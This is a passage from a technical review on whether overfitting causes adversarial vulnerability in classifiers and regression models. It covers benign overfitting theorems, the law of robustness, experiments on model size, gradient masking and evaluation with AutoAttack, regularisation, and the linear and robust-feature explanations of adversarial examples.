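| Moderate | At least a constant, but at most of order (log n)^t for some t below 1/2 | Once r reaches about n^(−1/d), the risk falls more slowly than any power of n |
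| High | At most a constant times σ, including an exact fit | The extra term grows like n·r^d, and the risk stops falling once r reaches about n^(−1/d) |

The low regime hardly counts as interpolation. Among 1,000 normally distributed errors, the largest is usually more than three standard deviations from zero, and δ has to be about that large. A model in this regime can ignore almost all of the noise, so its robustness is unsurprising.

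In the high regime, the risk grows without limit once r is somewhat above n^(−1/d). The interpolating model then does worse than one that always predicts zero, whose error under attack stays bounded.

Much smaller attacks also matter in the high regime. For one feature and a true function with a bounded slope, an attack changes the best rate once its budget r reaches about n^(−5/3), compared with about n^(−1/3) in the low regime. With 1,000 examples and ignoring constants, these budgets are 0.00001 and 0.1.

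### Simulations and a test on car data

Peng and Yang compared six methods on 80 points scattered around the curve x³ − x between −2 and 2, with noise of variance 0.5. They repeated the simulation 100 times. The table gives the median squared error, measured against the true curve.

| Method | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial fit, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same fit, moved to within 0.91 of each training value | 0.072 | 0.203 |
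| The same fit, moved to within 0.3 of each training value | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel interpolator (exact fit) | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour (exact fit) | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm neural network (exact fit) | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The singular-kernel method, a form of local averaging, overfits benignly. Without an attack it is nearly as good as the non-interpolating fit, but under attack its error is five times larger. An attacker with r = 0.05 can reach two of the 80 training points on average. With noise of variance 0.5, the extra term in the formula is about 0.7, most of the error of 0.827.

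The three local polynomial fits give the cleanest comparison because they differ only at the training points. Their ordinary errors are identical, but their errors under attack are larger the more closely they fit the noise. The neural network's figures are much less certain because their standard errors are nearly as large as the medians.

More data reduced the non-interpolating fit's error under attack but increased the singular-kernel interpolator's. In a simulation with a different curve and r = 0.1, when the sample grew from 80 to 300 points, the error fell from 0.191 to 0.121 for the non-interpolating fit and rose from 1.233 to 2.246 for the interpolator.

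They also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars in the Auto MPG dataset. For each of 100 random splits, they trained it on 300 cars and tested it on the other 92. In one version, the only inputs were weight and horsepower, each scaled to the range 0 to 1. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median ordinary error rose 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under attacks with r = 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Someone who looked only at ordinary error might think the extra training had done little damage.

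With seven inputs, fitting the training data increased the error under attack less sharply, as the theory predicts. If the cars were spread evenly through the cube, an attacker who could change every input by 0.1 would have an average of about 12 training cars within reach with two inputs, but only about 0.004 with seven. The real difference should be smaller because heavy cars tend to have powerful engines, so the inputs don't fill the cube. The extra inputs also help the network predict fuel economy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

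### What this means for images

The critical budget n^(−1/d) rises quickly with the number of features, d. The values below are for n = 50,000 training examples, roughly the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Features d | 1 | 2 | 7 | 20 | 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical budget | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.996 |

For CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072), the critical budget is almost the whole brightness range, far above the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. If images filled the cube evenly, the average number of training images within 8/255 of a new image would be about 10^−3,689, and the loss of robustness that Peng and Yang identify would be negligible.

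They nevertheless conclude that networks which interpolate their training data are "fundamentally incapable" of robustness. Their corollary applies to any network architecture, provided the average squared training error is at most a constant times σ²/n. But it shows only that the network's worst-case risk can't fall below the general limit, and with image-sized inputs, interpolation barely changes that limit unless the training set is unimaginably large. The result therefore can't explain why ordinary image networks are so easy to attack.

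The assumption that inputs fill the cube is also wrong for images, which occupy only a tiny part of it. With 3,072 features and 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10, the theory's term for ordinary error, n^(−2/(2+d)), is 0.99, which would mean that the model had learned almost nothing from the data. Real networks classify most CIFAR-10 images correctly, so they must be using structure that the theory leaves out.

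If images vary in only k directions, the density of training points depends on k instead of d, and the critical budget becomes roughly n^(−1/k). With 50,000 images, this budget is near 8/255 only if k is about three or four. At k = 10 it is still 0.34, about a third of the range.

Low-dimensional data create another weakness, because an attacker can move inputs outside the region where the data lie. In the linear example, a direction with no variance (λ = 0) adds nothing to ordinary error whatever its weight w, but an attack along it still shifts the prediction by rw. For ordinarily trained two-layer ReLU networks, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) prove in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that a gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space makes the network more vulnerable to such attacks without changing ordinary generalisation. They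 attribute this vulnerability to the gap rather than to noise in the labels.

In these results, the effect of adding dimensions therefore depends on whether the data vary along them. If they do, training points are further out of the attacker's reach, but if they don't, the attacker has more ways to change the prediction.

A low limit also doesn't mean that a particular model is safe. Peng and Yang's limit applies to the best possible interpolating model, which confines the noise to tiny regions around the training points. The minimum-norm linear model spreads the noise through its weights, so an attacker can exploit the noise without going near a training point. Paleka and Sanyal's small experiment with flipped labels suggested that networks may do something similar.

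### Classifiers that fit noise and resist attack

A model can also fit noise and remain robust. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove this for linear classifiers trained on attacked inputs. Each input in their data model is yμ + ξ, where y is the true class (1 or −1), μ is a fixed vector that separates the classes, and ξ is random noise in every coordinate. A small share η of the labels is wrong.

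A simple classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose there are 50 training examples, five of them with wrong labels. Each input has 10,000 coordinates, each with noise of variance 1, and μ has length 10. The classifier's weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

1. The 45 correct labels contribute 45μ and the five wrong ones −5μ, leaving 40μ, which has length 400. The noise in the 50 inputs adds a random vector of length about 707. The weight vector therefore has length √(400² + 707²), or about 812.
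2. A fresh input lies on average 40 × 100/812, or about 4.9, on the correct side of the boundary, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is almost always right, and still almost always right after an attacker moves the input an ℓ2 distance of 1.
3. For a training input with a wrong label, the input's own noise contributes about 10,000 towards the wrong label, while μ contributes about 4,000 against it. The input ends up about 6,000/812, or 7.4, on the wrong side.

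The classifier thus fits all five wrong labels, even when an attacker moves those training inputs by 1. Fitting these labels does no harm on fresh inputs, because two random inputs are typically about 141 apart and moving one by 1 hardly brings it closer to a mislabelled example.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for adversarial training. With enough dimensions, the adversarial error approaches η, which is close to the best any classifier could do because the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. The result requires the number of dimensions to be at least a constant times both n‖μ‖² and n² log n, the length of μ to grow faster than the fourth root of the number of dimensions, and the budget to be smaller than the margin by which a linear classifier can separate the training data.

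In simulations with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels, the length of μ grew with the dimension d. When the length was d^0.3 or d^0.4, the error under attack fell steadily towards 10% as d increased. When it was d^0.2, the error fell at first and then rose. The classifier had no training errors in any simulation. The attack budgets were small, however, at 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate.

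Fitting noisy labels can still make a classifier easier to fool if the attack is larger or has a different shape. If μ is spread evenly over all 10,000 coordinates, an ℓ∞ attack of 0.05 moves the input about 4 units towards the simple classifier's boundary and fools it on about 18% of inputs. If all 50 labels were correct, the same attack would fool it on about 4%. The theorem therefore requires the ℓ∞ budget to shrink as the number of dimensions grows.

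### Why the proofs disagree

The proofs don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions.

| | Minimum-norm regression | Best interpolating regression | Adversarially trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Squared error | Squared error | Share of wrong classes |
| Inputs | Many weak directions with a total variance small compared with n | A fixed number of features that fill a cube | At least about n² log n dimensions with substantial noise throughout |
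| Noise | Variance large compared with S/n | Normally distributed, with fixed variance | A small share of wrong labels |
| Error under attack | Grows without limit | Stops falling once r reaches about n^(−1/d) | Approaches the share of wrong labels |

Hao and Zhang say their result differs from that of Chen and colleagues because the noise in the latter is low. But their condition compares the noise with S/n, so the variance of the inputs matters as much as the noise. In the example with 50 inputs, the total variance of the noise directions is 10,000, or 200 times the number of examples. Each training input then has so much noise of its own that a small weight can fit its label.

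Minimum-norm regression on the same data would have a large squared error, because the high variance in the noise directions would shrink its predictions to roughly a third of their proper size. This shrinking doesn't affect a classifier's accuracy, which depends only on the sign of each prediction. Classification can therefore overfit benignly where regression can't, and in that setting the weights that fit the noise have a small norm.

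### Extensions to networks

Wang and colleagues call the claim of Chen and colleagues "questionable" because Chen's paper doesn't show that the trained classifier has a small training error under attack. The gap looks minor, because Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker's budget is smaller than the data's margin and rely on an earlier result that training converges to the classifier with the largest margin under attack. That classifier fits every training example even when an attacker moves the example within the budget.

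Wang and colleagues prove the result for networks with one hidden layer, including the training error under attack. For small enough attack budgets, the error on attacked test inputs is again close to the share of wrong labels. Their proof also requires the dimension to be at least of order n² log n. They note that medical data can look like this, with few patients and very many measurements from scans or DNA.

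*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a simplified transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the patches of an image against each other. One patch in each image carries the signal and the others contain random noise. When the attack budget is small compared with the strength of the signal, adversarial training focuses the attention on the signal patch. With a larger budget, the attention stays nearly uniform and the network behaves like a linear model, but it can still be robust if the signal is strong enough. Even larger attacks cause substantial error.

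This is weaker evidence that a model can fit noise harmlessly, because every label in the data is correct, so the network may memorise the random patches but never has to fit a wrong label. The theorem also requires the dimension of each patch to grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of training examples. For 100 examples and a target training loss of 0.1, each patch would need about 10^12 numbers, ignoring constants and logarithms.

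None of these proofs covers ordinary image datasets. Even if the unstated constant in the n² log n condition were 1, a dataset with 3,072 features could meet it only with about 30 or fewer training examples. MNIST, with 784 pixels per image and tens of thousands of images, is also far outside the condition. The adversarially trained network that Sanyal and colleagues tested on MNIST did not fit some of the wrong labels, whereas the classifiers in these theorems fit them all.

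## Would a smaller or simpler model be harder to attack?

A smaller or simpler model is only sometimes harder to attack. If it is too limited to fit wrong labels, it avoids the adversarial examples that those labels create. But it may also be too limited to learn the task, and every input that it gets wrong without an attack counts towards its adversarial error:

adversarial error = natural error + share of inputs that the model gets right but an attacker can spoil.

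An underfitted model can be perfectly stable under attack and still be useless. For example, a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer is wrong 90% of the time on ten equally common classes. No attack can change its answer, so its adversarial error is also 90%, whatever the perturbation budget. It has no adversarial examples under definitions that count only inputs the model originally got right.

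A very simple model can look good if it is judged by adversarial error alone. Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained MNIST network was only 6.4% accurate under FGSM, while a model that always answered "3" would be about 10% accurate with or without an attack. A fair comparison of a small model with a large one therefore needs the error rates on both clean and adversarial inputs.

### Robust boundaries can be more complex

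The simplest boundary that classifies the data correctly may pass too close to the points. Sanyal and colleagues show this with points on a square grid. A point's class depends on whether its coordinates add up to an even or an odd number, like the colours of a chessboard. The data occupy only two neighbouring diagonals. The points (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and so on are even, and the points (0,1), (1,2), (2,3) and so on are odd.

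A straight line halfway between the diagonals classifies every point correctly, but every point is about 0.35 from it. The nearest points of opposite classes are 1 apart, so a chessboard boundary can stay 0.5 away from every point. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 can therefore push every point across the straight line, but can't push any across the chessboard boundary.

Their theorem covers small discs around the grid points and guarantees much less. Above a certain budget, any straight line that fits the training data has an adversarial error of at least 0.0005, or one input in 2,000, even as its natural error tends to zero. A chessboard rule has no adversarial error up to a somewhat larger budget. The chessboard also has a lower VC dimension, the standard measure of capacity, than the straight lines by one, although it looks more complex.

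Limiting a model can help if the limit rules out fitting the noise but not the true pattern. In another example from the paper, inputs lie on a number line, close to whole numbers, and the class depends on certain binary digits of the nearest whole number. A model restricted to such rules must give the same answer for all inputs near the same whole number, so it can't fit a stray wrong label. It makes mistakes on noisy training data but, with enough data, has no natural or adversarial error at any budget below 1/4. A model that can assign any set of intervals to a class can fit each wrong label with a tiny interval around it. Its natural error can still be zero, but with enough data its adversarial error is at least 10%.

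Neural networks seem to be biased towards boundaries that are too simple. Sanyal and colleagues trained three networks to separate two classes of blobs in a plane: one with two layers of 100 units, one with two layers of 1,000, and one with four layers of 100. All three learned simpler boundaries than the nearest-neighbour rule, which kept a much wider margin. That rule does badly on noisy data, but these labels contained no mistakes. Even the network with 1,000 units per layer learned too simple a boundary, so adding parameters doesn't automatically produce a more complex one.

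Training on more detailed labels can push a network towards a more complex decision boundary. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine classes grouped into 20 coarse ones. Sanyal and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the coarse labels and another on the fine labels, then added up the second network's scores within each coarse class so that both could be tested on the coarse classes. The network trained on fine labels had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation size they tested. This supports their view that networks are fragile partly because they learn poor representations of the data. However, fine labels also carry more information, so the lower error may not be due to the shape of the boundary. The only attack they used was PGD.

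### The law of robustness

A model needs many parameters to fit noise and still be smooth. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of ℓ2 distance between inputs. If L is 2, an attack that moves an input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2.

Suppose a model with p parameters is trained on n examples with d features each, and the noise in the answers has variance σ². If the model's mean squared training error is below σ² by a margin ε, then with high probability

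L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Fitting n answers generally takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a constant L takes about nd. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 features, as in CIFAR-10, √(nd/p) comes to:

| Parameters p | 50,000 | 5 million | 154 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(nd/p) | 55 | 5.5 | 1 |

The inputs must satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property. The proof is easiest to follow for labels that are 1 or −1 at random:

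1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, the probability that its output differs from its average by more than t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the inputs.
2. The outputs cluster around a single value, so they can't often be near 1 and also often near −1. One of these has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
3. About half of the labels require the rare output. The probability that the function fits all n examples is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
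4. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the law.

With 1,000 examples, 100 features and L = 1, a single function fits the data with a probability of about e^(−100,000), so the model needs about 100,000 parameters to have a realistic chance of fitting it.

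Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters can be enough. In high dimensions, random training points are far apart, so a function can have a gentle bump at each point, reaching the right label there and falling to zero at a distance of 1. Storing the positions and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

Later work has relaxed several assumptions of the original theorem. The theorem limits the size of the weights, and Bubeck and Sellke proved that this limit is necessary for three-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) concerns an older conjecture that two-layer networks don't need it. Peter (2026) reports in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* that this conjecture has been proved up to one logarithmic factor for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. Peter's own extensions include models with several outputs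 and data whose successive inputs depend on each other.

Peter's version also has explicit constants, but the law guarantees little for a dataset of ordinary size. With 50,000 examples, 3,072 normally distributed features scaled so that inputs have length about 1, and only one parameter per example, the guaranteed L is below 0.1 even with the most favourable remaining settings. Fitting two random inputs with opposite labels, 1 and −1, already requires an L of about 1.4, because such inputs are about 1.4 apart. Peter did not try to optimise the constants. For now, the law describes how the necessary size grows but doesn't give a usable minimum for a particular dataset.

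### What the law leaves open

The law applies only to models that fit the data below the noise level. A small model that doesn't fit the noise can still be smooth, so the law doesn't rule out underfitting the noise as a defence. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping may therefore avoid the need for a large model.

Having enough parameters doesn't make a model robust either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on models that train only the weights on fixed random features. By their measure of sensitivity, these models were fragile at every size, while another type of model reached the smoothness possible under the law once it had about nd parameters.

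Compressing a large network doesn't avoid the law. In distillation, a developer trains a small network to imitate a large one. Bubeck and Sellke prove that this improves the trade-off between size and smoothness by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size. If a developer deletes weights instead, the choice of which weights to keep can store information about the data. In a version of the law for sparse networks that Peter attributes to Kumar, Luo and Sellke, this information counts towards the network's effective size.

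The requirement of nd parameters also depends on isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang studied more general data and concluded that a number of parameters proportional to n may sometimes be enough. This doesn't contradict the original law, because data with more structure can be easier to fit smoothly.

L is a poor measure of robustness for classifiers, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes L ten times larger without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It proves that for classifiers that fit noisy labels, and under some further conditions, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)). With one parameter per example and 3,072 features, that is about 0.018 for inputs of length about 1. Adding parameters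 raises this limit but doesn't guarantee a larger distance.

### Does the law explain real networks?

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, who adversarially trained MNIST networks of different sizes. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, no better than always guessing the same digit, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

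MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but real digits vary in far fewer directions. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, nd (the number of examples times the effective dimension) is between about 1 million and 10 million. This is closer to the experimental range than the 60,000 parameters implied by the classical rule of one per example. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The effective dimension is uncertain, and the law concerns training error and ℓ2 distance, while the experiments measured accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks.

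They apply the same reasoning to ImageNet, which they treat as 14 million images of about 200,000 values each. Assuming an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude lower, they estimate that a robust model needs 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion, and they suggest that robust ImageNet models may not have existed simply because networks were too small. But they also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40. That would make nd about 560 million, a parameter count that some of those networks already had. The argument for much larger models therefore depends on ImageNet's effective dimension, which is not well known.

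Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between the law and error on attacked test data as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards solving it. Suppose a model has a mean squared error of R on its clean training data, and an attacker can move inputs an ℓ2 distance of ρ. The attack changes each prediction by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². The test error can't be below the noise variance σ², so the generalisation gap under attack is at least

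σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

For example, with σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.09 and the gap is at least 0.16. A smooth model that fits noise can therefore look robust on its training data but do worse on new data.

From this gap, More and colleagues derive a lower bound on L that grows like n^(1/d). With n = 50,000 examples and d = 3,072 features, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, so the bound hardly increases with more data. When they consider only functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depends on the attack budget. Neither result involves the number of parameters, so they don't show that larger models have lower adversarial error on test data. They also consider only squared error and report no experiments.

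### Experiments on model size

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether small or large networks are harder to attack. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Chen, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence on both sides. In 1993, Fu and Chen claimed that networks with fewer units were less sensitive to small changes in their inputs. Sagawa and colleagues found that very large models can rely more heavily on misleading features, such as an image's background. However, Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks withstood PGD better, and Borji later replicated this. In linear models, extra parameters can help or harm, depending on the setting.

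Some of the disagreement could come from failed attacks. A network can disrupt the gradients that PGD relies on without being robust, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a network's score for the right class exceeds every other score by 200. The other classes then have probabilities of about 10^(−87), which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are also zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point. Dividing all the scores by 100 would leave every prediction unchanged and let the attack work. If large networks give more extreme scores than small ones, PGD could make them look more robust than they are.

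Chen, Demetrio and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with stronger checks. They trained two types of network on 3,000 MNIST images and a ResNet on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, each at ten widths. They attacked the networks with 100 steps of PGD and then with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Three of these use gradients, and the fourth, Square, searches at random and uses only the model's outputs. They also ran an automated test for known signs of a failed attack and found none.

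The larger networks had lower error under both attacks, even at sizes where extra parameters no longer improved clean accuracy. This is good evidence that extra parameters don't in themselves make a network easier to attack. But the training sets were small, and the largest ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.3, far below the ℓ2 norm of 1.74 that an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can reach. The result may not hold for stronger attacks.

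Von Berg and colleagues found a similar trend in networks with four or eight hidden layers and up to 2,048 units per layer. The average distance to the decision boundary increased with width before levelling off. They included only networks that reached at least 99% training accuracy, so the experiment compares interpolating models of different sizes and doesn't test underfitted ones. They estimated each distance by enlarging an attack until the prediction changed, so a weak attack would overestimate the distance.

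In adversarial training, a larger network also did better under AutoAttack. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) report that a ResNet-18 scored 82.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 48.5% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The much larger WRN-34-10 scored 86.1% and 52.2%. The two also differ in architecture, so size may not explain the whole difference.

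### How weak attacks hide a loss of robustness

Pang and colleagues' results show how much a conclusion can depend on the attack used for testing. One way to make adversarial training gentler is to stop strengthening each training attack soon after it fools the network. One version of this raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.5% to 86.6% and barely changed its accuracy under ten steps of PGD, from 53.6% to 53.2%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to 46.0%.

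In a milder case, two of the training set-ups in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) improved robustness under a combination of FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

Comparing attacks can reveal masked gradients. If Square, which uses only the model's outputs, succeeds more often than the gradient-based attacks, the gradients are probably unreliable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses this check on its ResNet-18 and finds that Square is the weakest of the four attacks, as expected.

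AutoAttack can also fail against defences that add random noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, because the same attacked image may fool the classifier on one attempt but not the next. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that AutoAttack's version for random defences accepted an attacked image after a single success, which could be luck, and this made the defences look more accurate than they were. Testing each candidate image 20 times and keeping the most damaging one brought the results close to those of a PGD attack designed for randomness.

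### Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing

Regularisation makes a model simpler without removing parameters. In linear regression, weight decay shrinks the weights, which limits how far an attack can shift a prediction. For a classifier the connection is weaker, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves the decision boundary where it was. Weight decay reduces a classifier's adversarial error only if it moves the boundary.

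Most measurements come from adversarially trained networks. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay could lower accuracy under attack by more than 7 percentage points. Networks with weaker decay learned faster but were more prone to robust overfitting, in which error on attacked test data rises during adversarial training. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tested five weight decay values on CIFAR-10, using a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

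| Weight decay | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD (%) | 48.3 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 82.5 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 83.8 |

Both accuracies peak at the middle regularisation value, so making the model simpler helped only up to a point. These figures come from PGD alone, so some of the variation could reflect how well the attack worked.

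*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) used AutoAttack to compare ordinary weight decay with a version that adjusts its strength during training. Networks trained with the adaptive version had considerably smaller weights but often had a lower training loss, so small weights don't necessarily mean that a network underfits.

It is much less certain that weight decay can replace adversarial training. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) argued in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that weight decay is better because it works across a broader range of conditions. Their work predates AutoAttack, and claims from that period need retesting with stronger attacks.

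Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than fully confident in each label, had a small effect in Pang and colleagues' experiments. The best setting raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 49.2%, and stronger smoothing gave a smaller gain.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dropout. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout makes networks slower to fit random labels, so it might reduce the vulnerability that wrong labels cause. This is an inference from how networks memorise noise, not a measured effect on adversarial error.

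### Why adversarially trained models look underfitted

Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 adversarially, and it lost accuracy on clean images, including those it trained on. It lost more accuracy when the ℓ2 budget used in training was larger.

| Training budget | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.98 | 95.25 | 4.73 |
| 0.25 | 97.23 | 92.77 | 4.46 |
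| 1.0 | 86.03 | 81.62 | 4.41 |

At a budget of 1.0, the training and test errors are both high and close together, the usual sign of underfitting. The same architecture fits the clean images almost perfectly after ordinary training, so it has enough capacity for them, but it underfits the harder task of classifying attacked versions of the images too.

A smaller, ordinarily trained network with 82% test accuracy wouldn't necessarily have the same robustness. It would make more mistakes on clean images, but it wouldn't have learned to keep its decision boundary away from the images it classifies correctly.

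Part of the lost accuracy comes from rare examples that the network no longer memorises. Suppose one unusual dog in the training set looks so much like 20 ordinary cats that the difference is within the attack budget. An ordinary network can label the dog correctly by making an exception at that one point. An adversarially trained network would have to label a whole region as "dog", including attacked versions of the cats, so it could misclassify all 20 cats. It makes fewer errors by misclassifying the dog, but it then also misclassifies similar dogs in the test set.

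Sanyal and colleagues looked for such cases in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For each test image that a robustly trained network misclassified, they examined the ten most influential training images among those it also misclassified. A training image's influence is how much training on it improves a model's chance of classifying the test image correctly. They found pairs of training and test images that looked extremely similar to each other but unlike the rest of the training set. An ordinarily trained network had classified both images in each pair correctly.

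They reproduced the effect with two-dimensional data, where each class consisted of separate circles of different sizes. Ordinary networks classified every circle correctly but left very thin margins around many of them. Adversarially trained networks kept wide margins around the large circles but misclassified small ones. The small circles contained no wrong labels, so these misclassifications were real errors.

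These experiments make the mechanism credible, but Sanyal and colleagues chose the image pairs by eye and don't estimate how much of the 13.6-point fall in test accuracy comes from rare examples. If 5% of test images depended on memorised exceptions, ignoring those exceptions could lower test accuracy by at most 5 points.

Researchers also disagree about whether the loss is avoidable. Sanyal and colleagues note that some earlier arguments for an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness assume data that no classifier can separate robustly. They cite evidence that the classes in real image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and blame the representations that networks learn. Von Berg and colleagues argue that even the most accurate possible classifier has only a certain average distance to its boundary, so increasing the distance beyond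 that must eventually reduce accuracy. Both can be right, because a network far from the best possible classifier may still have room to improve in both accuracy and robustness.

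## Do adversarial examples arise without overfitting?

Adversarial examples also arise in models that are not overfitted in any sense. Fitting wrong labels creates some of them, but a model can be easy to fool even if it has fitted no noise, has no generalisation gap and had unlimited training data. Researchers have proposed several other causes, and their explanations differ on whether more data would help and on transfer, where an attack made for one model also fools another.

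| Proposed cause | Would unlimited clean data remove the vulnerability? | Should attacks transfer between models trained on separate data? |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to accidents in one training set | Yes | Rarely |
| Many small changes that add up in a nearly linear model | No | Often, because the models learn similar weights |
| Patterns that predict well but are easy to disturb | No | Often, if the models learn the same patterns |
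| Boundaries close to the data in a space with many dimensions | No | Only if the boundaries are similar |

Several of these causes can operate in the same model, as can the bias towards overly simple boundaries.

### Small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed overfitting and extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift its score by

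εmn.

The budget limits the change to each input, so the total effect on the score grows with the number of inputs.

Suppose each example consists of 1,000 numbers and belongs to class 1 or −1. Every number averages 0.1 in class 1 and −0.1 in class −1, with independent noise of variance 1. The sign of a single number matches the class only 54% of the time. But the sum of all 1,000 averages 100 or −100, with a standard deviation of about 32, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who subtracts 0.2 from every number in a class 1 example lowers the sum by 200, which moves its average from 100 to −100.

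| Change to each number | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 94% | 50% | 0.1% |

Random changes of 0.2 in either direction would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by only about 6. The rule gives every number a weight of 1, which is the best choice for this data. It wasn't trained on any examples, so it can't be overfitted.

A large number of inputs doesn't by itself make a model fragile, because the score of an unattacked example grows with n too. If each number averaged 1 instead of 0.1, the sum would average 1,000, and a shift of 200 would do no harm. The attack succeeds when the budget is larger than the signal in each number. Having many inputs matters because it lets a model be accurate even when each signal is tiny.

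Goodfellow and colleagues found adversarial examples for logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained on the MNIST digits 3 and 7. The model has 785 parameters and was trained on about 12,000 images, so it has little capacity to memorise them. Its test error was 1.6%, but an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.25 raised it to 99%. That budget is large, although people can still read the digits easily. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed a large network's classification of an ImageNet photograph with a budget of only 0.007, about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

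A deep ReLU network is not exactly linear, but it divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The result rules out exact linearity, but the path from an image to its FGSM version can cross many regions while the network's slope changes only moderately. FGSM uses a single gradient and still fools ordinary MNIST networks on most images, so a linear approximation is often good enough to find adversarial examples.

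### When accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied data like the 1,000 weak numbers, but with one strong number added, which is 1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. An attacker limited to small changes can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong number is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack. Using the weak numbers raises ordinary accuracy above 99% but makes the classifier vulnerable to attack.

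No classifier can avoid this conflict. Let δ be its natural error and p the probability that the strong number is right. If the attacker can change each weak number by twice its average, the accuracy under attack is at most

δp/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack. With 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76%. The main part of the argument runs as follows:

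1. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong number indicates the wrong class. A classifier with a natural error of δ can follow the strong number in at most a share δ/0.05 of these cases.
2. In the other 95%, the strong number is right. The attacker shifts the weak numbers until they look exactly like those of the other class.
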